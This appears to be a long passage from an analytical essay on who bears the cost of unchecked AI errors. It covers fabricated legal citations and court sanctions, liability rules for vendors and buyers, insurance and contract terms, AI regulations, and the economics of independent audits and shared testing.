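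Microsoft's new division between standard and premium logs suggests a cheaper arrangement. Every customer now gets the basic records, and those who pay more get longer retention and better analysis tools. A customer can wait until something goes wrong to buy analysis, but only if the records were kept.

Keeping basic records of AI use needn't cost much. If each of the billing office's 50,000 claims involved 440,000 characters of text, a year's records would take up about 22 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of two to three cents per gigabyte, storing them would cost around 50 cents a month. Protecting the records would cost more, since they would contain patients' details and attract thieves. But if the office discovered in March that its tool had been misreading a treatment code since January, it could use the records to find the affected claims and correct the bills.

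## Who pays when an unchecked error does harm

If the billing office never notices a wrong code, other people have to correct it. A receptionist at the doctor's practice spends 20 minutes on the phone with the insurer, a clerk there reopens the file, and the patient spends an evening looking for old letters. The office's accounts show only the few minutes the AI tool saved its coder.

*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI work to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to put right later. The debt usually grows, because an error takes more work to fix once other people have acted on it. But the person who sends out the unchecked work often leaves its errors for a judge, teacher, client or colleague to fix.

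Suppose an employee saves an hour by having an AI tool write a report and not checking it. Six readers then spend 15 minutes each finding out that the figures are wrong, so together they lose an hour and a half. If the readers work for the same company, a manager may notice the lost time and insist on a check. If they are customers, the company keeps the hour it saved and records a productivity gain.

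Readers used to have some protection against careless work, because the length, polish and coherence of a piece of writing gave a rough idea of the effort behind it. Fahn and Li describe "workslop", AI drafts that look polished but have little substance. Readers who can no longer rely on those signs have to read everything carefully.

*AI Debt* offers a framework for describing these costs but does not measure them. Courts provide better figures because judges record whose time a false citation wasted and sometimes order the responsible lawyer to pay for it.

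### What a false citation costs

A lawyer can look up 15 citations in about 15 minutes. If the lawyer doesn't, the opponent and the judge each have to do it. When they find an invented case, the judge usually demands an explanation, may hold a hearing, and has to write a decision about the lawyer's conduct as well as one about the dispute.

Errors about real cases take longer to find. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge checked each citation in a brief. One was to pages 295 and 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The opinion also didn't contain the statement the lawyer attributed to it, which someone could discover only by reading it.

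Judges complain that this work displaces other cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that one of the country's busiest courts had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. A magistrate judge in New York had to research the law on AI misconduct instead of settling a routine point of procedure. Nobody compensates the people whose cases are delayed.

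Opponents sometimes get their money back. In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). Using rates introduced by an Oregon appeals court, the court imposed a fine of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, for a total of $15,500. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports a further $94,704 in costs and legal fees, about six times the fine. A local lawyer who had barely taken part owed 15% of that amount. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a single false citation.

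An order to pay doesn't guarantee payment. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. They had already tried to collect the money themselves, but he had given them the "runaround."

An opponent who doesn't check can lose too. The ABA Journal describes a case in which a lawyer failed to notice two invented cases in the other side's letter and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeals court agreed this was an error but held that the lawyer's client had lost the right to complain about it. So lawyers have good reason to check everything their opponents cite, which doubles the work.

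Clients can suffer the largest loss, even though most of them can't judge a legal brief. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, describes how Alabama's supreme court dismissed a family's appeal because their lawyer had cited cases that didn't exist. Smyth is the general counsel of LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools as a safer alternative to chatbots, but the family's loss doesn't depend on whether those tools are safer. In another case, covered in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the court entered judgment against a defendant because the lawyer repeatedly made false citations.

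### Whether penalties have changed behaviour

Most lawyers whose false citations reach a judge's decision pay nothing to the court or the other side. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Damien Charlotin's database of such decisions in October 2026. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. The payments include fees owed to opponents as well as fines. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries.

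| Penalty | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Usual range, according to a New York magistrate judge in April 2025 | $1,500 to $5,000 |
| Median recorded payment by US lawyers, to October 2026 | $3,000 |
| Federal appeals court, March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees |
| Law Society Tribunal in Ontario, June 2026 | C$31,150 in costs |
| Oregon winery case, total to March 2026 | $110,204 |

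The $31,150 Ontario figure is the highest in Canada, according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Small penalties remain common. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in November 2026 and spared a third.

Looking up 15 citations costs about $75 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 penalty alone justifies the lookup only if an unchecked brief has more than a 2.5% chance of leading to one. ComplexDiscovery suggests that firms calculate the penalty under Oregon's price list as if every citation were false, and compare it with the cost of checking. For 15 citations the penalty would be $7,500, a hundred times the cost of the lookup. But this comparison ignores how likely the penalty is. If one unchecked brief in 200 led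 to the full penalty, the expected fine would be $37.50, half the cost of the lookup. Lawyers also risk losing clients and their licence, which probably matters more to many of them than the fine.

In the March 2026 decision in the table, the Sixth Circuit set a high fine because it believed smaller ones had proved inadequate, though it didn't say that AI had produced the false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that courts apply penalties unevenly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge complained that the errors had made the court's work harder.

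The number of cases per quarter has nevertheless started to fall. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. The fourth quarter stood at 117 with more than a month to go. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database tracks legal decisions, not all false citations, so recent figures can rise as he finds more decisions, and any change in lawyers' habits shows up late.

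Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best model from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 came out in 2025, so the test doesn't rule out an improvement in the tools lawyers used in 2026.

Fines are a less likely explanation, because courts seem to have imposed them less often. Langham (2026) counts 97 monetary sanctions in 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 in 668 cases in 2026 up to late July (9%). Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to fines, and a few very large penalties could have frightened lawyers more than many small ones. A better test would compare Oregon with similar states before and after Oregon introduced its price list.

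Some courts are now writing the duty to check into their rules. Florida's supreme court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). California's bar and Texas have proposed similar rules.

### Whom to hold liable

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. The American judge Roger Traynor had expressed a similar idea in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. *Product liability* quotes his view that responsibility should fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards" of defective products.

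For a false citation, the least-cost avoider is the lawyer who files it, because that lawyer's one lookup saves two others. With billing tools, the least-cost avoider depends on the error. If a tool misreads the same treatment code in 10,000 offices, each office would need a $1,100 test to discover it, or $11 million in all, while the vendor might find and fix the fault for $50,000. But if a clerk gives the tool the wrong patient's notes, only the office can catch the mistake, and it can do so in seconds. A rule that made either the vendor or the office pay for all the harm would give the other too little reason to be careful, unless their contract corrected for it.

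Security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the buyer should be liable. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he compares AI agents to employees. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful people with an error-prone tool.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) shows that making only the buyer liable is enough if the buyer can pay for the harm. In the paper's model, the chance of harm depends on how much the manufacturer spends on safety and how careful the buyer is. A buyer who will have to pay for all the harm takes the right amount of care and is willing to pay more for a safer product, so competing manufacturers supply one.

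A judgment-proof buyer does neither. It takes too little care, buys a product that is too dangerous and uses it too much. Hay and Spier's remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the buyer can't. If the harm is d and the buyer's assets are w, then

buyer pays the smaller of d and w; manufacturer pays the rest.

A company with $200,000 in assets might have a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 million of harm with an AI tool that saves it $8,000 a year. If the vendor had to cover the $1.8 million the company couldn't pay, that would average $18,000 a year, and the vendor would raise its price by that much. The company would then stop using the tool, as it should, because the tool does an average of $20,000 of harm a year to save $8,000.

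The vendor might find a better solution, such as restricting the tool's access to customer records. If this cost $1,000 a year and limited the harm to $500,000, the vendor would have reason to pay for it, because its average liability would fall from $18,000 to $3,000 a year. The company would not, because any accident would still bankrupt it. The company would then pay $4,000 more for the tool and expect to lose $2,000 of its own assets, so it would still gain $2,000 a year by using it. The $8,000 saving would also exceed the $6,000 total cost of the restriction and the remaining expected harm.

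The company itself still takes too little care because it has only $200,000 to lose. Hay and Spier's rule corrects the vendor's safety spending and the price, but they don't claim that it solves this problem.

### When careful buyers pay for careless ones

The main objection to vendor liability is that a vendor that can't tell its customers apart has to charge all of them for the harm that a few cause. *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (Hylton, 2013) discusses a similar complaint, that product liability acts as a tax on products and the premium paid by buyers is much larger than the cost of compensating the injured.

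Hay and Spier give an extreme example. A product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge $13, one cent more than the safe buyers will pay. They leave, and the price rises to $310, which the harmful buyers will still pay. For every 100 potential buyers, the total benefit falls from about $296 to one cent.

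The numbers are contrived, but they show that it matters which buyers leave when the price rises. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than safe ones, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall always works better in the model than holding only the buyer liable. AI buyers with thin margins are probably sensitive to price. A higher price would mostly drive out harmful users if these buyers also check the least, but it could drive out some of the most careful users if many of these buyers are high-volume companies with strict controls on their work.

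An AI vendor that runs its tool on its own servers can see how customers use it after the sale, which a maker of guns or lawnmowers can't. The vendor could charge less to customers who keep a person in charge of payments, or refuse to connect the tool to the bank account of a customer who doesn't. This would reduce the subsidy from careful buyers to careless ones, but the vendor would have to watch its customers more closely than some would like, especially those who handle medical records.

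Buyers who can pay for harm may also choose a product that is safer than it needs to be. The ordinary product's price includes the cost of other buyers' unpaid claims, so a solvent buyer would pay once through the price and again after an accident. Solvent buyers can avoid this by choosing a very safe and expensive product, because buyers with few assets don't want it. Hay and Spier conclude that when only a few buyers are insolvent, holding only buyers liable is better.

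It is also unclear which supplier should pay. A model developer, a software company and a cloud provider may each supply part of the billing office's tool. Hay and Spier raise the same question about the Oklahoma City bombing, which involved fertiliser, fuel and a rented truck supplied by different companies.

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in March 2026 over 21 motions and several other filings that a former claimant had used the chatbot to draft in a case she had already settled. ComplexDiscovery reports that Nippon Life puts the cost of responding at about $300,000 and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. OpenAI calls the complaint meritless. Vaquill found that people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database, and few of them could pay a bill that size.

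### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators can also require a minimum level of safety before anything goes wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make a product less safe if it applies only to the last company in the chain.

In their model, a developer builds a general AI system, and a specialist then adapts it to a particular use, as a maker of billing software might. Each can add to its safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest example, with equal shares, each earns

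½ × final safety − (its own contribution to safety)².

Without a rule, each contributes 0.25, so the final safety is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference or give up the product. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, while the specialist's falls to 0.005.

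In the same example, a minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, lowering safety from 0.5 to 0.38, because the developer would again leave all the work to the specialist. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, since the developer would earn more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs take this form and the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule backfires whatever the split. In another example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to specialists made two of the three products less safe.

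Rules for both companies can help everyone. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies would not do this without the rules, because once the developer has done its part, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised.

The gain in profit depends on customers paying for safety. If customers can't see the added safety, or if the harm falls on outsiders, stricter rules would probably cost the companies money. In the economic model, the developer can also respond to the rule for one specialist, while a real developer sells the same AI model to thousands of companies in different industries. Still, the analysis shows how a rule for downstream companies could cut their margins and raise the developer's profit.

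### What contracts and insurance cover

Vendors' standard contracts put most of the loss on the buyer. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms in 2025, customers had to judge whether an output was accurate enough for their purpose. Both vendors agreed to defend customers against claims that outputs infringed copyright, but they limited most other liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

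With such a limit, the vendor's liability falls when its prices fall. If the billing office used Luna directly for its 50,000 claims, it would pay $8,000 a year at the June 2026 price and $750 at the September price. At a total loss of $50 per wrong claim, $750 would cover 15 wrong claims, but a 4% error rate would produce 2,000. The office might not recover even the $750, because a vendor that never promised accuracy hasn't broken its contract by getting a code wrong. A large hospital group can negotiate better terms, but a small office usually has to accept the standard ones.

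Catalini, who coined the phrase "liability as a service", expects the profits to go to companies that understand AI risks well enough to underwrite them, according to MIT Sloan. A vendor that accepted liability for wrong codes would also save its customers some testing costs, because its willingness to pay would be evidence that the tool works.

In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and vendors can't use contracts to exclude their liability. People can claim for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. The directive would therefore help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool, but not one who paid an incorrect bill.

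Insurance could cover some of what contracts leave out, but insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. Exclusions like Berkley's matter more to the billing office, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, while a wrong bill is a professional mistake. An office that buys an AI tool could find at its next renewal that its policy no longer covers the tool's errors.

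Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London that pays if a tool performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the tool first. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time dropped to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. It wouldn't necessarily cover losses from the 5% of answers already expected to be wrong, so the buyer would still need to check for those.

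Insurance can also make buyers less careful. Suppose a company expects to lose $10,000 a year and could halve that by spending $3,000 on checking. If an insurer covers all the losses for a fixed premium, the company gains nothing from checking. The insurer can restore the incentive by leaving the company to pay most of each loss, or by cutting the premium by more than $3,000 if the company proves that it checks. But that discount leaves the insurer less than $2,000 of the $5,000 that checking saves, so it would lose money if an assessor charged $2,500 to examine the company's checks. Insurers may therefore offer inspections and discounts to large buyers, but send small ones a questionnaire and exclude some losses from their coverage.

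### What the law requires of small buyers

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer, and its duties depend mainly on what it uses the system for. An employment agency that uses AI to rank applicants has a high-risk system, for example, but a shop that uses it to draft advertisements doesn't. Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with enough authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They also have to tell people when such a system is used to make decisions about them.

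These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a buyer's reasons to check come mostly from other laws, its contracts and its own losses.

Small companies get no general exemption from the deployer duties. Most of the Act's concessions, such as simpler documentation and priority access to regulators' test programmes, help companies that build AI systems rather than buy them. Small buyers do face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The July 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to companies with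 fewer than 750 employees and revenue of up to €150 million.

A fine based on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. For an employment agency with revenue of €1 million and a 3% margin, the maximum fine of €30,000 equals a year's profit. An agency with the same revenue and a 30% margin could pay it with about five weeks' profit. The maximum rises most steeply just above the size limit. A company with 800 employees, revenue of €160 million and a 3% margin could face a €15 million fine, about three years' profit. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so few companies are likely to pay the maximum.

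US states differ in how they treat small deployers. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk-management programme and writing impact assessments if they didn't train the system on their own data, used it as the vendor intended, and passed on the vendor's impact assessment. Exempt companies still had to take reasonable care and tell people about the system. The legislature later postponed the law from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so the original text shows how such an exemption can work but may not reflect what Colorado companies must do now.

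The Colorado exemption moves some of the work to the vendor, which can write one assessment for thousands of customers. That makes sense where the tool makes the same errors everywhere. It works less well where the errors depend on the buyer's own cases, because no one is then required to test the tool on those cases.

California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply only to companies covered by its privacy law. The law covers a company if its yearly revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or if it makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing that data. The billing office would therefore be exempt, but a supermarket chain with the same 3% margin would have to comply. Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in hiring since January 2026, even for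 employers with a single employee.

None of these thresholds depends on a company's margin, and the number of employees is becoming a poor measure of the harm a company can do. A company of ten with an AI tool can now screen as many job applicants as a department of 100 once did, but a 50-employee threshold would exempt it.

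## Who hires the auditor and how testing can be shared

Laws that require an audit usually leave the company to choose and pay the auditor. Suppose an employment agency needs a yearly audit of the AI tool that ranks its applicants. One auditor charges $10,000 and spends $8,000 on testing the tool properly. Another charges $5,000, spends $1,000 on testing, and always reports that it found nothing wrong. The agency saves $5,000 by hiring the second auditor, who also earns twice as much profit. At a 3% margin, the agency would need about $167,000 in revenue to earn that $5,000.

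This conflict of interest arises only when the report is for someone other than the agency. An agency that wants to know whether its tool works has no reason to pay for a flattering answer. But if the report is for a regulator or a client, the agency benefits from a favorable report whether or not it is accurate, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to write one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

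*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause a lot of pollution must submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

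Gujarat already had safeguards against dishonest audits. An auditor could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

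The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
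- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The colleges repeated the measurements and found that only 41% did. Many of the auditors' figures were suspiciously close to the limit, as the table shows.

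| System | Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | Colleges' readings in the same range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

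Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the authorities had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

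The size of this effect is uncertain because a few factories in the usual system had extremely high readings. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the readings. And if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

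The new system cost 21,000 rupees more per audit than factories normally paid, plus the cost of the repeat readings. The researchers raised this money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether factories would have accepted a levy to cover it.

Repeat checks could be easier for AI tools than for factories, whose pollution changes from day to day. If an auditor keeps the test cases and the vendor keeps the same version of the tool available, a second tester can run the same test. But an accurate report would change little unless the tool's buyer had something to lose from a bad one.

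### When customers want a lenient test

Competition usually helps customers get what they want, which is a problem if they want to pass a test they should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most of the facilities also repaired cars, so a driver who passed might come back and spend thousands of dollars there.

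Car testing facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor up to the sixth made them more lenient. New facilities, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient. Bennett and colleagues conclude that differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the pattern.

Klein and Leffler argue that the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest because customers want good quality. In emissions testing it has the opposite effect, because the driver wants a pass and other people breathe the fumes. An employer who needs a favourable audit of a hiring tool is in a similar position. AI auditing is also a young industry with many new firms, and in New York new firms were the most lenient emissions testers.

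The design of the test also matters. Competition increased leniency much more for cars whose results were easy to manipulate. Under the older tailpipe test, a mechanic could make a temporary adjustment or test a different car. An AI auditor who lets the client choose the test cases gives the client a similar opportunity to manipulate the results.

A regulator could keep some of the benefits of competition by having auditors bid for the right to test every company in a district. Auditors would compete on price and accuracy before the contract began, but companies couldn't threaten to switch auditors afterwards. The regulator would still have to repeat some of the tests, since an auditor with a local monopoly could become careless.

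### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, leaves employers to hire their own auditors. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose job applicants or employees for promotion must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The duty falls on the employer even though most employers lease these tools from vendors.

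The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. It reports the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

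In the first months of the law, few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover the one they used. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers can use the same tool and have different duties, and an outsider can't tell whether either has judged its duty correctly.

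An employer may also prefer to keep a bad result private. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but *Null Compliance* warns that a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8, may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications. The city had no central collection of audits, and some earlier results disappeared when employers posted new audits at the same web address.

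Gerchick and colleagues also found that the audits lacked race or sex data for many applicants, which can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 300 men and 81 of 300 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 400 applicants didn't state their sex. If 200 of them were men and 200 were women, and the tool selected 80 of those men and 30 of those women, the true ratio would be 0.65.

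The city also failed to check the audits carefully. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city's hotline operators sent 75% of the staff's calls about hiring tools to the wrong place.

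The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper reports that the department promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write clearer procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

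Stronger enforcement would give employers more reason to publish an audit, but they would still choose and pay the auditor. It would also hurt employers with thin margins most. At $1,500 a day, 20 days of fines would wipe out an annual profit of $30,000.

### When one test can serve many buyers

The city's rules let several employers share one audit based on their combined data, as long as any employer that has already used the tool contributes its own. This saves money, but the combined data can hide what happens at each employer. Suppose two employers receive the same number of applications, half from men and half from women. The tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women at the first employer, and 20% of men and 30% of women at the second. The shared audit shows a selection rate of 25% for each sex and a perfect ratio of 1, although each employer's own ratio is 0.67.

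How useful a shared test is depends on how much the tool's error rate varies between buyers. If the average error rate is p and buyers' own rates have a standard deviation of d around it, even an enormous shared test tells a buyer only about as much as a local test of

p × (1 − p) / d² cases.

Suppose a billing tool has an average error rate of 4%, with a standard deviation between offices of one percentage point. The shared test then gives an office as much information as about 384 of its own claims, slightly more than the billing office needed for its own $1,100 evaluation. If the standard deviation is three points, the office could learn as much by checking about 43 of its own claims, which would take its coder little more than four hours.

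A shared test should therefore cover several different buyers and publish a separate result for each. A small rural hospital could then look for the result from a hospital like itself, or see that the results vary too much to rely on. Many buyers will do best to combine a shared test, which finds the faults that occur everywhere, with a small local sample, which finds problems specific to their own records or patients.

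Rural hospitals would benefit most from shared testing, but they are likely to differ from the large hospitals where developers build and test models. *Closing the Digital Divide*, a guide from the American Hospital Association, says that many rural hospitals lack the patients, expertise and money to adapt or maintain AI models. It still advises them to revalidate every AI tool each year. Microsoft, which sells AI to hospitals, sponsored the guide.

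Published estimates of the work involved vary widely. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2022 that auditing two clinical models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours, spread over eight to ten months. At $100 an hour, that is about $5,750 per model. Researchers at Duke University put the cost of validating a kidney disease model and bringing it into use at nearly $220,000 in 2017. The Duke figure is too high for an evaluation alone because it covers much more than testing. The Stanford figure excludes the cost of building a team that knows how to do an evaluation.

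A typical hospital uses AI in about nine ways. If each use needed a yearly audit as long as Stanford's, the audits would take about 520 hours a year, a quarter of one full-time analyst's work. A large hospital could easily afford this. Several small hospitals could share an analyst, as members of a hospital system already can.

### Existing programmes

Most public testing programmes are designed for companies that develop AI rather than those that buy it. In 2023 the EU and its member states began funding four networks of testing facilities, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million over five years. Small companies can get discounts at these facilities. The AI Act also requires each country to provide a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test a system under a regulator's supervision. Small companies can use the sandbox for free, except for exceptional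 costs. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025.

The UK's medicines regulator runs a similar programme for medical AI, the AI Airlock, whose pilot took five products. In 2025 the UK government announced an £11 million fund to develop better ways of testing AI. These programmes can help a small buyer indirectly, by improving the products on sale. But a clinic can't simply send a finished product to one of these programmes to find out whether it works on the clinic's own patients.

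Singapore has done more for organisations that use AI. Its AI Verify project offers free testing software, and a pilot in 2025 matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Although the software is free, the buyer still has to find test cases and someone who understands the results. The pilot was also too small to show what such a service would cost if thousands of small businesses used it.

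In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. In 2025 it named two private companies as its first testers. Republican members of Congress had objected to such laboratories in 2024, partly because large hospitals and technology companies could be judging their competitors' products.

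The Health AI Partnership, which Duke University helped to found, instead coaches clinics and hospitals with few resources. Rural hospitals may also get help from a five-year, $50 billion federal programme that began in 2026. States can spend the money on AI, among many other things, but they don't have to spend any of it on testing. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* reports that 56% of rural hospitals and 81% of urban ones used predictive AI in 2024, so a state might well buy more tools before it pays to test the existing ones.

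### Who should fund shared tests

The table compares four ways to pay for a test that many buyers can use.

| Source of money | Who gains | Who can free-ride | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor fees | The vendor, if it passes, and its customers | Rival vendors that learn from the published faults | The vendor, unless someone else assigns the tester |
| A pool of buyers | Members, especially small ones | Other buyers who see the result | The members, often led by the largest |
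| Insurers | Insurers with fewer claims, and their policyholders | Other insurers that cover the same tool | The insurer |
| Taxes | Buyers, vendors and people whom errors would harm | Vendors and buyers that contribute little in tax | The government or the body it funds |

Vendor fees are the easiest to collect because the vendor already bills every buyer. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, a thorough test costs $60,000, and a second tester repeats a fifth of it for $12,000. The total comes to $7.20 per customer. But if the vendor hires the tester, it may choose a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by collecting vendors' fees in a central pool, paying the testers from it and assigning them at random. Small vendors would still be at a disadvantage, since a vendor with 100 customers would have to charge each one $720 for the same testing.

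A pool gives buyers more control, but each would rather let the others pay. Suppose 100 companies use a tool and a $60,000 test is worth $1,500 to each of them. If 50 join the pool, they pay $1,200 each and gain $300. A company that stays out and reads the report gains the full $1,500. The pool could keep the report secret, but then the other 50 companies would miss out on a combined $75,000 in benefits, even though sharing the report with them would cost nothing. A trade association can avoid much of this problem by funding the test from dues that its members already pay for other services.

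An insurer has a similar problem. If it covers a tenth of a tool's users, it gets only about a tenth of the savings in claims from a public test. It also has little reason to look for errors that its policies exclude, even if those errors harm many people.

If taxes pay for verification, nobody has to persuade each beneficiary to contribute. Jane Wu, an economist who co-wrote *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, proposed public funding at a town hall held by California state senator Josh Becker's office in July 2026. In her slides, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), she recommends funding verification "as a public good" through shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries. The slides don't include a budget.

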